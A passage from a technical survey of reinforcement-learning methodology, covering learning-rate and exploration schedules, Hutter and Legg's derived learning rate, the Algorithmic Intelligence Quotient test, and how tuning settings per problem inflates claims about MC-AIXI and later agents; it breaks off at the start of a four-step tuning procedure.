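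A vanishing learning rate works badly if the correct values change. Suppose a lever gives a reward of 1 on 90% of the first 1,000 pulls and on 40% of pulls after that. An agent with α = 1/n gives every past reward the same weight, so it needs another 9,000 pulls before its average estimate is within 0.05 of the new value. With a constant α of 0.1 it needs only 22, because the weight of old rewards shrinks by a tenth with every update. However, the estimate is noisier and fluctuates around 0.4 with a standard deviation of about 0.11. Lowering α to 0.01 reduces this to 0.035 but lengthens the adjustment to 230 pulls. The best value for a task depends on how often the environment changes and how noisy it is.

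A learner that keeps adjusting can have an advantage even when the environment doesn't change. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* presents a small constructed problem where continual adjustment does better than any method that converges, then shows the same effect in computer Go. This can happen when a learner has too few parameters to describe the whole task, because it may do better by refitting them to whichever part of the task it is in. A table with a separate entry for every state and action doesn't have this limitation, but its targets move for another reason.

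### Why plain averaging can be extremely slow

Q-learning's targets contain the agent's own estimates, so the early targets are usually wrong. A learning rate of 1/n gives them the same weight as the later, better ones.

Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, analyzed how long the estimates take to come close to the correct values under different schedules. With α = 1/n, their bound on this time grows exponentially in 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent (10 if γ = 0.9, 100 if γ = 0.99). With α = 1/n^ω and ω between 1/2 and 1, the bound grows only polynomially. They also gave a simple example in which learning with α = 1/n does take exponentially long, so the exponential bound isn't just a weakness of the proof.

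One state and one action are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the action always leads back to the same state with a reward of 0. The correct value is 0, but the estimate starts at 1. The target is γ times the current estimate, so each update multiplies the estimate by 1 − α(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and α = 1/n, the estimate goes from 1 to 0.9, 0.855, 0.827 and 0.806 in the first four updates. After 100 updates it is still 0.59, and after a million it is 0.24. It falls in proportion to n^(−0.1), so halving it requires the total number of updates to grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. For γ = 0.99 the factor is 2^100.

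The table gives the number of updates that bring the estimate down to 0.1 under four learning rates.

| γ | α = 1/n | α = 1/n^0.75 | α = 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32 | 11 | 18 | 45 |
| 0.9 | 5 billion | 1,900 | 90 | 230 |
| 0.99 | 6 × 10^99 | 12 million | 900 | 2,300 |

Every schedule except the constant rate meets the Robbins–Monro conditions, so the theorem guarantees convergence even in the case that would take 6 × 10^99 updates. The constant rate performs well here only because the example has no noise.

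The fourth column shows that 1/n becomes small too early. Eventually 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n) also falls in proportion to 1/n, but with γ = 0.99 it is still 0.5 after 100 updates, when 1/n is 0.01. With this rescaled rate, the agent therefore discards its early targets much faster, though it also averages out less of the noise. *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) derives error bounds for Q-learning with both linear and polynomial decay, in the simplified setting where each step updates every table entry. To use the rescaled rate, the experimenter must know γ, as they will if they chose it.

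Another option is to lower α linearly to zero, α_t = η(1 − t/n), where n is now the length of the whole run and η is the starting rate. *Sharp asymptotic theory for Q-learning with LDTZ learning rate and its generalization*, a 2026 theoretical analysis of this schedule, faults the two usual choices because a constant rate leaves a persistent bias and polynomial decay can be prohibitively slow. The linear schedule keeps α fairly large for most of the run and removes noise near the end. But someone still has to choose η and, as with a linear schedule for ε, know the run's length in advance.

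### A learning rate computed from visit counts

Hutter and Legg (2008), in *Temporal Difference Updating without a Learning Rate*, tried to derive the learning rate instead of choosing it. They first considered how to estimate the value V_s of each state s under fixed behaviour, which is a simpler problem than Q-learning.

Let v_k be the return the agent actually receives from step k onwards. A good estimate V_s should be close to v_k for every step k at which the agent was in s. Hutter and Legg therefore minimised the squared error

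½ Σ λ^(t−k) (v_k − V_{s_k})²

over all steps k up to the present step t. The number λ, at most 1, reduces the weight of old evidence. With λ = 1 everything counts equally. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V_s N_s = the sum of λ^(t−k) v_k over all visits to s

where N_s is the number of visits to s, with old visits counting for less if λ is below 1. In other words, V_s should be the weighted average of the returns that followed those visits.

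The agent can't compute this yet because the returns include future rewards. The next step splits each v_k into the rewards already received and the discounted return from the present state onwards. The agent doesn't know the second part, so it substitutes its current estimate for the present state. This gives

V_s N_s = R_s + E_s V_{s_t}

Here R_s collects the known rewards, and E_s is the eligibility trace of s. The trace rises by 1 at each visit to s and shrinks by the factor λγ at every step, so it is large for states the agent has visited often and recently. Solving these equations and rewriting the solution as a change from one step to the next gives an update for every state s after a move from s_t to s′:

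V_s ← V_s + E_s β [ r + γV_{s′} − V_{s_t} ]

β = N_{s′} / [ (N_{s′} − γE_{s′}) N_s ]

This is TD(λ), the standard method for learning state values with eligibility traces, except that β replaces the learning rate α, which the experimenter must tune.

Hutter and Legg argued that the ratio N_{s′}/N_s in the formula makes the update larger when the agent knows the next state better than the current one. That explanation is doubtful, because N_{s′} also appears in the other factor. Dividing by N_{s′} gives β = (1/N_s) / (1 − γE_{s′}/N_{s′}). If the agent hasn't visited s′ recently, E_{s′} is close to zero and β is about 1/N_s, however well the agent knows s′. If recent visits make up a large share of all visits to s′, β is larger. For instance, with N_s = 10, N_{s′} = 4, E_{s′} = 2 and γ = 0.9, β is 0.18 instead of 0.1.

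This correction matters when the agent keeps returning to the same states, because the targets then depend heavily on the estimates the agent is trying to correct. In the one-state example above, with λ = 1 and the visit count starting at 1 as in Hutter and Legg's printed algorithm for control, the estimate falls to 0.1 after 17 updates if γ = 0.9 and after 46 if γ = 0.99. With a plain 1/n learning rate, the same drop took 5 billion updates for γ = 0.9 and 6 × 10^99 for γ = 0.99.

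HLQ(λ) applies the same update to state-action pairs within Watkins's Q(λ), the version of Q-learning with eligibility traces. The experimenter no longer has to choose α, but still sets λ, γ, the exploration rate ε and the starting values in the table. Choosing λ also partly replaces choosing α, because λ controls how quickly the agent forgets.

### How well the derived rate worked

Most of the paper's tests concern value estimates under fixed behaviour. The first used a chain of 51 states in which the system steps left or right at random, with a reward of 1 at one end and −1 at the other, and γ = 0.99. Hutter and Legg found no constant α with which TD(λ) was competitive. With a high α it learned quickly but then got stuck at a large error, and with a low α it learned slowly at the start. Schedules of the form κ/t always did poorly, as the theory of 1/n rates would suggest for such a high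 γ. With a well-chosen κ, κ/√t and κ/∛t performed much closer to the new method, though neither beat it. Neither schedule meets the second Robbins–Monro condition, so the conditions were a poor guide to which schedule would do best in a run of practical length.

A second test used a shorter chain in which one of the rewards switched between −1 and 0.5 every 5,000 steps. The best λ for the new method fell from 1 to about 0.9995, which gives it a memory of roughly 2,000 steps. The method learned faster than a tuned TD(λ) at the very start, but no faster after the later switches, and Hutter and Legg weren't sure why. A likely reason is that the visit counts start near zero, which makes the first updates large, but are still high when the reward switches. The method can't detect a change, so someone who expects one has to lower λ beforehand.

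For control, Hutter and Legg used Windy Gridworld, a 7 × 10 grid in which wind pushes the agent upwards in some columns. The goal gives a reward of 1 and sends the agent back to the start. Despite considerable tuning, Sarsa(λ) never finished with a discounted future reward above 5.0, which corresponds to reaching the goal about every 20 steps, while the shortest route takes 15. Averaged over 500 runs, a version of Sarsa(λ) with the derived learning rate learned a little more slowly at first but finished higher. HLQ(λ) had only a modest advantage over a tuned Q(λ), and Hutter and Legg considered the main benefit to be having one fewer setting to tune.

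These results are encouraging for a method with no α, but its inventors picked the tasks and did all the tuning. The paper contains no proof that the method converges, and a handful of environments is too few to show whether a learning-rate formula will work in most others.

### Drawing test environments at random

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) used the term "environment overfitting" for the general problem. A designer who develops and tunes a learner on one environment can get a high score that depends on that environment's peculiarities. The same four researchers argued in *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning* that published results often reflect the best parameters found in an ad hoc search on very few environments, and may not carry over even to similar ones.

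Their remedy is to define a distribution of environments and test the learner on several drawn from it. For example, a researcher might write a program that generates mazes with different sizes, walls and exits, tune the learner on some of them, and report its score on new ones. Settings that suit only one maze would then do little to raise the reported score.

Whiteson and colleagues demonstrated the idea with tile coding, which divides continuous measurements such as position and speed into overlapping grids so that a learner can keep its values in a table. Their version adapts to the range of the measurements. This is useful when the range differs between environments, but adds little in a single fixed environment, where a designer could enter the range by hand. They also discussed how to summarise scores that aren't on a common scale, because the environments with the largest rewards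 can otherwise dominate the average.

Sampling mazes doesn't remove overfitting altogether, because someone has to decide which mazes the generator produces and how often, and a designer can still fit the settings to that distribution.

A trained policy can also overfit its environment. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that deep reinforcement-learning agents adapt poorly without further training when the task changes, even if the change makes the task easier. Whiteson and colleagues described a different failure, in which the agent may learn each task from scratch but its designer has chosen settings that work only on some of them.

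### The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, used a far broader distribution, computer programs made of random symbols. The measure in the title is an earlier proposal by Legg and Hutter to define an agent's intelligence as its performance over all computable environments with bounded total reward:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V_μ

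Here V_μ is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ, so simpler environments count for more. No one can calculate this sum, because there are infinitely many environments and no general procedure finds the shortest program for each.

The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ, replaces the sum with a sample. The test generates random bits until they form a complete program, so a particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). It runs the agent on each program for a fixed number of steps without discounting and averages the rewards V̂_i:

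AIQ estimate = (V̂_1 + V̂_2 + … + V̂_N) / N

The formula needs no weights because short programs already appear more often in the sample. Several programs can produce the same environment, and each one makes that environment more likely to be selected.

Legg and Veness chose BF as the programs' language, which they call the reference machine. BF is a minimal language with eight instructions that move along a tape of cells, change their contents, loop, read input and write output. They added a ninth instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could be unpredictable. At each step the program reads the agent's recent actions. Its first output becomes the reward, on a scale from −100 to 100, and its second becomes the agent's next observation. The test discards programs that take more than 1,000 computing steps to respond or that lack an instruction to read or to write.

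One extra random bit decides whether the test reverses the sign of every reward. Suppose an agent that moves at random earns an average of 60 per step on some program. It earns −60 on the reversed version, so its average over the two is zero. The same is true of any agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that always takes the same action. An agent must therefore respond to its rewards to average above zero. For example, if a program returns the agent's latest action as the reward, a learner can discover that the highest action gives a reward of 100, and that the lowest action does so on the reversed version. It can therefore approach 100 on both. Legg and Veness ran every program both ways, which also made the estimates more precise.

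### How the agents ranked

The comparison included six agents. Random picks actions uniformly. Freq keeps an average reward for each action, ignores observations and explores at a constant rate. Q(0) is Q-learning without eligibility traces. The others were Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, which learns a predictive model of its environment, uses it to plan and needs much more computation than the other agents. Each test used 10,000 sampled programs, except for MC-AIXI, which required too much computation to run on that many.

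With 100,000 steps per program, the agents ranked, from lowest score to highest, Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI. Random scored zero, as expected. Shorter trials lowered the scores of all the learners, since they had less time to use what they learned. The order of the simpler agents stayed the same at every length, but MC-AIXI lost its lead in short trials. Legg and Veness's first attempts to modify it to do well in short trials failed. Which agent is "most intelligent" on this test therefore depends on how long the agents have to learn. In a separate test with 50,000 steps, more planning effort consistently raised MC-AIXI's score, but letting it condition on longer histories stopped helping beyond a depth of 8.

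The paper reports the best settings from parameter sweeps for every agent except Random. This is cross-environment tuning, because each setting was judged by its average score over many programs, with no separate ε or α for each program. That requirement is much stricter than Auer and colleagues' search for the best c on each bandit. HLQ(λ) met it without a learning rate to tune, which is better evidence for Hutter and Legg's formula than results on a few hand-picked tasks. However, the paper doesn't report how many settings the sweeps covered, so it is hard to tell how much of each score came from the search.

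### How general is a random program?

An AIQ score measures generality relative to BF. A language built around lists would make environments that can be briefly described with lists more common, and one built around logical rules would do the same for logical puzzles. Legg and Veness acknowledged that a badly chosen machine can make the measure misleading. They argued that BF was a simple and natural choice, and that they had not searched for a machine that gave sensible results, since BF was the first one they tried.

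They also varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, and allowed more computing time. The ranking stayed qualitatively the same. But these are small changes to one machine, and an independent replication found the results less stable. Vadinský (2018), in *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, reproduced the scores of Freq, Q(0), Q(λ) and HLQ(λ) well but got different values for MC-AIXI. Contrary to the original results, changing the number of available actions had some effect. He concluded that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its own settings, and that agents with many parameters need a demanding parameter sweep before their scores are meaningful.

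Many of the sampled environments are very simple. Almost 40% of the legal programs have ten symbols or fewer, and Legg and Veness found that those with fewer than five don't make interesting environments. Freq can score well above zero only where one action is better than the others whatever the agent observes, so its success suggests that such environments are common. Longer programs also appear, and the researchers couldn't understand many of those with about 30 symbols. But a random program is probably very unlikely to produce a maze with a distant exit, or anything like the physics of CartPole. A good AIQ score is therefore weak evidence that an agent would do well in those tasks with the same settings.

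The average also doesn't show how an agent's scores vary across programs. An AIQ of 50 could come from an agent that does fairly well on almost all programs or from one that does perfectly on half and learns nothing on the rest. The distribution of scores would distinguish them. The first agent would usually be the safer choice for someone with a new task and no time to tune.

### Reruns with neural networks

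The original comparison predates the spread of deep reinforcement learning. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested two methods that use neural networks to learn a policy directly, Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO). With enough training, both reached a maximum AIQ comparable to that of ordinary Q-learning. The differences were large with little training, when both started lower than Q-learning and PPO learned faster than VPG. Vadinský and Dvořák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, later extended the work to Q-learning with neural networks.

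Neural networks may still bring a benefit even though the maximum scores are similar. Q-learning can keep a table when there are only a few possible observations, as in BF with five symbols. Networks are most useful when there are too many states for a table, and this version of the test hardly measures performance in that case.

The results for VPG and PPO also depended on a hyperparameter that tabular Q-learning doesn't have, the number of steps an agent takes before each round of updates. With 4,000 steps per round, an agent in a trial of 1,000 steps would never update its policy. A smaller number would let it start learning sooner, but each update would use less data and be noisier. The best choice can therefore depend on how long each trial lasts, even when one setting has to serve thousands of random programs.

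## General-purpose agents on nine toy problems

MC-AIXI had the highest AIQ score in long trials, which tested it on thousands of random programs with the same settings. When its designers first presented it, they used nine hand-picked problems and changed the settings for each one, so those results are better evidence about the algorithm than about any single agent.

### An approximation to AIXI

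AIXI is Hutter's theoretical agent for unknown environments. It considers every program that could have produced its experience so far, gives a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), and takes the action with the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of future steps. No computer can do this exactly. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) presents the first approximation that can run in practice, an agent called MC-AIXI(FAC-CTW). It replaces the programs with context trees, which predict each bit of the next observation and reward from up to D of the most recent bits. If a pattern of recent bits has come up four times, followed by 0 three times and by 1 once, the tree gives a probability of (1 + ½)/(4 + 1) = 0.3 that a 1 comes next. The agent averages the predictions of all trees up to depth D, with more weight on simpler trees. To choose an action,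 it uses Monte Carlo planning, which randomly simulates several hundred possible futures of m steps each with this model, and takes the action with the best average result.

AIXI has no exploration rate. If it plans over its whole life, it will try an unfamiliar action whenever the information is likely to pay off later. MC-AIXI can afford to look only 2 to 12 steps ahead, so it would ignore information that pays off after that. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions, with probability

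ε_t = ε_0·β^t

at step t. (They write γ for the decay factor β.) They count this as one of the agent's two main limitations. The other is that context trees of limited depth can't predict complicated environments, such as ones with real images or sound. The theory behind the agent offers no help in choosing ε_0 and β, so the designers had to supply them.

### The problems and their schedules

Most of the nine problems hide part of the state from the agent. The 1d-maze is a row of four cells, one of which gives a reward, and every cell looks the same. In the 4×4 Grid, reaching the bottom right corner gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to another cell at random, and the agent never sees where it is. In the Cheese Maze, the agent senses only the walls around it, so it can confuse one corridor with another.

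In Tiger, one of two doors hides a tiger (reward −100) and the other a pot of gold (+10). Listening has a reward of −1 and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time. Extended Tiger adds a chair. The agent must stand up before it can open a door, but listening only helps while it is sitting.

Three of the problems are games. The agent plays TicTacToe against an opponent that moves at random, and loses 3 points for an illegal move. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, the opponent always repeats rock after winning with it and otherwise plays at random. The agent plays Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker, against an opponent that uses an equilibrium strategy. The last and by far the largest problem is a version of Pacman in which the agent senses only nearby walls, the smell of food, and whatever is in its line of sight.

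The expected number of random actions over an unlimited run is the sum of a geometric series:

ε_0 + ε_0β + ε_0β² + … = ε_0/(1 − β)

The table gives this total for each problem, along with the amount of experience after which Veness and colleagues found near-optimal play and the schedule's value of ε at that point. They gave no such amount for Pacman, where nobody knows the optimal policy.

| Problem | ε_0 | β | Expected random actions | Steps to near-optimal play | ε at that point |
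|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d-maze | 0.9 | 0.99 | 90 | 5,000 | practically 0 |
| Cheese Maze | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 9,990 | 2,500 | 0.78 |
| Tiger | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 9,900 | 25,000 | 0.08 |
| Extended Tiger | 0.99 | 0.99999 | 99,000 | 50,000 | 0.60 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.9 | 0.9999 | 9,000 | 25,000 | 0.07 |
| TicTacToe | 0.9999 | 0.999999 | 999,900 | 500,000 | 0.61 |
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 99,900 | 10,000 | 0.90 |
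| Kuhn Poker | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 9,900 | 5,000,000 | practically 0 |
| Pacman | 0.9999 | 0.99999 | 99,990 | – | – |

The totals differ by a factor of about 11,000, almost entirely because of β. The differences in ε_0 alone would change the total by only 11%.

Veness and colleagues also chose D and m for each problem, with D between 32 and 96 and m between 2 and 12. No two problems have the same four settings, so the results come from nine differently configured agents. Tuning D and m for each problem is easier to justify than tuning the decay factor, β. Larger values of D and m make the agent more capable but slower, and the team picked a compromise for each problem. Someone with a faster computer could use large values throughout. β is harder to set in advance because exploration can last too long as well as end too soon.

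### Swapping two schedules

With the 1d-maze schedule, an agent playing TicTacToe would choose only 0.6% of its moves at random at step 500 (ε = 0.006), and would make an expected 0.6 random moves after that, however long it played. It can finish at most 166 games in those 500 steps, because a win takes at least three moves. With the TicTacToe schedule, the agent would still choose 99.9% of its moves at random at step 500, and it needed 500,000 steps to play near-optimally.

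The agent might still learn to play well, because its random opponent produces varied positions and its planning can lead it to try unfamiliar moves that might pay off within nine steps. But if its early games led it to undervalue a good opening, it would have almost no random moves left to correct the mistake. Veness and colleagues don't report any runs with swapped schedules, so the size of the loss in performance is unknown.

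The opposite swap would leave the 1d-maze agent with an ε of 0.995 at step 5,000. Under its own schedule, the agent had reached near-optimal play by then. Half of its moves would still be random after 690,000 steps. The agent would score very poorly on rewards counted during learning, but the study counted them differently.

### Scores without exploration

Veness and colleagues measured an agent by turning off its exploration at various points, running it for 5,000 steps, and averaging the reward. This test-phase score can differ greatly from the reward the agent earns while learning.

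The best strategy in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors is to throw scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to throw paper. It earns 0.25 per round, and MC-AIXI matched that in its test phase after 10,000 steps. At that point, its exploration schedule still made 90% of its training moves random. Even an agent that knew the best strategy would earn only about 0.015 per round with that much exploration.

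The gap is larger in Tiger. A random action loses about 30 points on average, because it opens a door two times in three without regard to where the tiger is. After 25,000 steps, MC-AIXI earned 1.12 points per step in its test phase. With ε at 0.08, the same play would lose more than 1 point per step during learning.

Test-phase scoring is reasonable if the question is what the agent has learned. But because extra exploration doesn't directly lower the agent's score, it is less clear that nine schedules were necessary. A single slow schedule, such as the one for TicTacToe, might have done well on several of the problems or even all of them. It would probably do worst in Pacman, where an agent that moves at random runs into walls and ghosts and rarely reaches the situations a skilled player would see. The designers chose a different schedule for each problem, but the published settings don't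 show how much worse a single schedule would have done.

The length of a schedule doesn't necessarily follow from the difficulty of the problem, either. In Kuhn Poker, near-optimal play took 5 million steps, but ε had fallen to 0.00004 after the first 100,000, so the agent made practically no random moves during the remaining 98% of its training. The deal already varies the cards, and the long training was probably necessary because the best possible strategy earns only 1/18 of a chip per round, which is small compared with the luck of the deal.

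### Tuning the two rivals

The study compared MC-AIXI with two other general-purpose algorithms. U-Tree groups histories into states, and splits a state when a statistical test indicates that its histories lead to different future rewards. Active-LZ predicts what comes next with a method derived from Lempel–Ziv data compression, and uses those predictions to compute the value of each action.

Veness and colleagues tuned U-Tree for each problem to make the comparison as fair as possible, which resulted in six different agents for eight problems. They used a constant ε of 0.05 on six problems, 0.1 on Tiger and 0.2 on the Cheese Maze. The learning rate α was 0.05 on six problems and 0.01 on the other two. They also varied how often the algorithm tested for splits.

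Active-LZ used the same settings on every problem, with ε = 0.95 and a discount factor of 0.99. Veness and colleagues also tried ε values of 0.05, 0.2 and 0.5, and schedules that lowered ε over time, but were surprised to find that these all did slightly worse in testing. Such a high exploration rate makes sense when the score excludes exploratory moves, because those moves give the model varied data without lowering the score. The result is also some evidence that MC-AIXI could have performed adequately with one slow schedule, although the two algorithms learn in different ways.

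MC-AIXI matched or beat U-Tree and Active-LZ on every problem where the study compared them, and approached optimal play on the eight with a known optimum. U-Tree did well on most of them, but its tests for splits were so slow that it could complete only about 50,000 steps in two days. Active-LZ kept improving but learned much more slowly, and it listed every possible observation and reward, which was too slow for TicTacToe.

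A further experiment replaced MC-AIXI's planner with a cruder one that doesn't build up a multi-step plan. The average reward per step fell by at most 0.05 on seven of the eight problems, but on Extended Tiger it fell from 3.97 to −0.97, because the agent has to listen, stand up and open a door in the right order. Veness and colleagues concluded that learning an accurate model matters more than planning on most of these problems. If so, the exploration schedule may be an important part of the agent, since it determines much of the data the model learns from.

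The comparison between MC-AIXI and Active-LZ is the least even. MC-AIXI had its own settings for every problem, while Active-LZ had a single setting chosen after a few trials, so their scores differ partly because of tuning. The results show how well Active-LZ does with one setting across all these problems, but not how well MC-AIXI would.

Veness and colleagues noted that the options in U-Tree's splitting rule can change its performance dramatically, and wrote that this sensitivity "somewhat limits the algorithm's applicability" to general reinforcement learning. They did not apply the same test to MC-AIXI. It may be less sensitive than U-Tree, but they chose its settings separately for each problem, so their results can't show whether it is.

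### "For every" and "for some"

These results support one of two claims that are easy to confuse:

- For every environment, some setting of the algorithm works.
- Some setting of the algorithm works for every environment.

An algorithm can have a working setting for every environment without having one setting that works in all of them. For example, an algorithm might have ten settings, each of which solves a different one of ten environments. From the same hundred results, a researcher who tunes it on each environment can report ten successes out of ten, while a user who has to pick one setting gets one out of ten.

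The weaker claim can be true even of an algorithm that learns nothing. As an extreme example, an algorithm's only hyperparameter could be a list of actions, which it carries out in order. For any maze with a fixed start and no randomness, some list leads to the exit, so the algorithm "works" on every such maze after tuning, even though the person who chose the list solved the maze.

MC-AIXI learns TicTacToe from experience, since two hyperparameter values can't contain a strategy for the game. The experiments used four different decay factors, so the choice of factor gives the agent at most two bits of information about each problem, roughly how long to keep exploring. But this is the information an agent lacks when it faces an unfamiliar problem, just as a bandit learner doesn't know the gap between its two best levers.

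A user also couldn't easily infer the right schedule from the problem. Schedule length doesn't consistently increase with observation length, although TicTacToe has both the longest observations, at 18 bits, and the longest schedule. The 1d-maze and the 4×4 Grid both have uninformative one-bit observations, but their totals of random actions differ by a factor of 100. Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors has shorter observations than the Cheese Maze but ten times as many random actions.

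### The clock and the choice

The schedules in this study have two independent faults. ε falls with elapsed time regardless of what the agent has learned, and the designer picks the numbers separately for each environment.

| | Same rule for all problems | Rule chosen for each problem |
|---|---|---|
| Constant ε | Active-LZ | U-Tree |
| ε falls with the clock | No agent in this study | MC-AIXI |

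If MC-AIXI had used the TicTacToe exploration schedule on all nine problems, it would still have stopped exploring after a few million steps, even if a new part of the environment opened up later, because the schedule depends on the number of steps taken. But its scores would have measured the performance of one fixed agent, and a user could have applied that agent to a tenth problem without a hyperparameter search.

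U-Tree has the opposite weakness. Its constant ε lets it notice a late change, but someone with a tenth problem wouldn't know whether to set ε to 0.05 or 0.2. The eight reported results don't show how an agent with either value would do across the set.

The two faults also have different remedies. Tying ε to visit counts or to the agent's progress removes the dependence on elapsed time, but the designer may still pick a new threshold or step size for each problem. This per-problem tuning is a fault in how the researcher runs the experiment, and it can affect any hyperparameter, including ones that stay constant during a run. Choosing one value for all the problems removes it, even if that value belongs to a crude schedule.

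### What the study set out to show

The best defence of Veness and colleagues is that they were trying to show only that the theory of AIXI could lead to a practical algorithm, not to establish the stronger claim. Nobody knew this before their work, and one working configuration for each problem is enough to show it. They also tuned U-Tree separately, printed the settings for all three algorithms, and released their code, so readers can see how the schedules differ.

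The agent is also general, because it has no built-in knowledge of mazes, doors or card games. It receives observations and rewards as strings of bits, and the same learning and planning code processes them in all nine problems.

Descriptions of the results sometimes claim more than the experiments show. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation*, a shorter paper on the same project, that AIXI's generality "can be largely preserved". This fairly describes the algorithm, within the limits of what context trees can predict. But AIXI is a single agent that needs no exploration schedule, and the experiments on the nine problems don't show that a single version of MC-AIXI preserves its generality. The later AIQ test is better evidence that one does, though its random programs include few tasks like these.

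### A 2026 comparison on three of the problems

The MC-AIXI experiments have since become a benchmark for newer agents. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, which predicts the return that would follow each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. It doesn't model its environment or plan ahead. A practical version, AIQI-CTW, makes these predictions with context trees. Kim and Lee compared it with MC-AIXI on Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, Kuhn Poker and the 4×4 Grid, using eight seeds each.

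The two algorithms had very different schedules and run lengths.

| Problem and agent | ε_0 | β | Learning period (steps) | ε at its end | Whole run (steps) | Simulations per planned move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, MC-AIXI | 0.999 | 0.99999 | 5,000 | 0.95 | 10,000 | 200 |
| Kuhn Poker, MC-AIXI | 0.99 | 0.9999 | 5,000 | 0.60 | 10,000 | 200 |
| 4×4 Grid, MC-AIXI | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 5,000 | 0.61 | 10,000 | 40 |
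| All three, AIQI-CTW | 0.999 | 0.9999 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 100,000 | none |

In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, MC-AIXI's exploration rate at step 5,000 is 0.999 × 0.99999^5,000, or about 0.95. On average, it chooses only about 130 of its first 5,000 moves by planning. Even with perfect knowledge of the opponent, it would average a reward of less than 0.01 per round at that exploration rate. AIQI-CTW starts with the same exploration rate but lowers it ten times as fast, reaching its minimum of 0.01 after about 46,000 steps.

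If ε stayed near 0.95 after step 5,000, MC-AIXI's second 5,000 steps would be almost as random as its first. Kim and Lee took their baseline from pyaixi, a Python implementation of MC-AIXI. Its PyPI documentation describes an example run in which the agent explores at random for 500 steps and then uses what it has learned for another 500. The C++ package on which pyaixi is based follows the same pattern. Hutter and Visentin's *MC-AIXI-CTW* describes log files from runs with 5,000 steps of exploration followed by 5,000 steps that evaluate the learned policy. Kim and Lee's settings have the same numbers, so exploration most likely stopped at step 5,000, and ε dropped from 0.95 to 0 at once.

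If so, the high exploration rate did less damage than it seems. Kim and Lee plotted a running average of reward that mostly reflects the latest thousand or so steps, so by the end of the run it would include almost nothing from the exploration phase. Random moves are also quick because the agent doesn't need to plan them, so the first 5,000 steps would take up little space on a plot against computing time. They would be much more noticeable on a plot against environment steps, and Kim and Lee give both kinds.

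The small amount of experience and planning is probably a bigger handicap. In the original study, MC-AIXI needed 5 million steps to play Kuhn Poker near-optimally. Here it had 10,000, or 0.2% of that. In the 4×4 Grid, it had 40% of the steps and 8% of the simulations per move that the original study lists for near-optimal play. In Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, it had enough steps but only 4% of the simulations.

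Kim and Lee write that they used the default settings of Veness and colleagues, except for a shorter run and fewer simulations in the 4×4 Grid, but their baseline also differs in other ways. The original learning settings used 500 simulations in all the problems, while the baseline used 200 in the two games. In the 4×4 Grid, the original ε_0 was 0.9, while the baseline's was 0.999. This makes little difference, since ε at step 5,000 would be 0.55 with the original value instead of 0.61. The lower number of simulations could matter more, especially in Biased Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the original agent used 5,000 per move to reach near-optimal play.

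AIQI-CTW had the advantage in all three problems. Kim and Lee limit this claim to restricted computation, and note that MC-AIXI can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more. The limited claim is believable because AIQI-CTW saves the time that MC-AIXI spends on simulations. It doesn't show that AIQI-CTW would learn more from the same experience if both agents were properly tuned. How much an agent can compute in a given time also depends on the software. According to its documentation, pyaixi is about ten times slower than the C++ version even with a fast Python interpreter, and about a hundred times slower with the standard one. A C++ version of MC-AIXI could have done far more computation in the same time, although AIQI-CTW, which Kim and Lee adapted from the same code, would have sped up in C++ too.

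AIQI-CTW belongs in the empty cell of the table of clocks and choices, because its exploration rate falls with elapsed time but Kim and Lee used the same schedule for all three problems. In the 2010 study, the total number of random actions on these problems ranged from 9,000 to 99,900. AIQI-CTW beat the baseline on all three with one schedule, which is modest evidence that such different schedules weren't needed, though the baseline was weak and AIQI-CTW is a different algorithm. It was still not one agent across the problems, because the tree depth and horizon, both copied from MC-AIXI, varied by problem, as did the number of levels into which it divides returns.

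Kim and Lee did prove the stronger kind of claim for AIQI. For any tolerance, however small, there are settings with which the agent eventually comes within that tolerance of optimal in every environment of a broad class. The exploration rate in the theorem is a small constant that doesn't have to be chosen separately for each environment. The proof relies on the strong assumption that the predictor gives some weight to the true distribution of the agent's returns. The theorem also doesn't limit how long the agent may take, and on a toy problem with 10,000 or 100,000 steps, the choice of schedule matters because it affects that time.

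## One setting for six small control problems

*Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024) requires each algorithm to use a single setting for a whole set of environments, whereas MC-AIXI's designers did not have to choose one exploration schedule for all nine of their problems. An algorithm's score is its average across the environments with that setting. The team, largely the same one that wrote *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to know whether this test ranks algorithms reliably and how well common algorithms would do on it.

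### A small sweep, then a fresh test

The experimenter starts with a set of environments and a list of settings for each algorithm. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Run every setting in every environment a few times, for example three.
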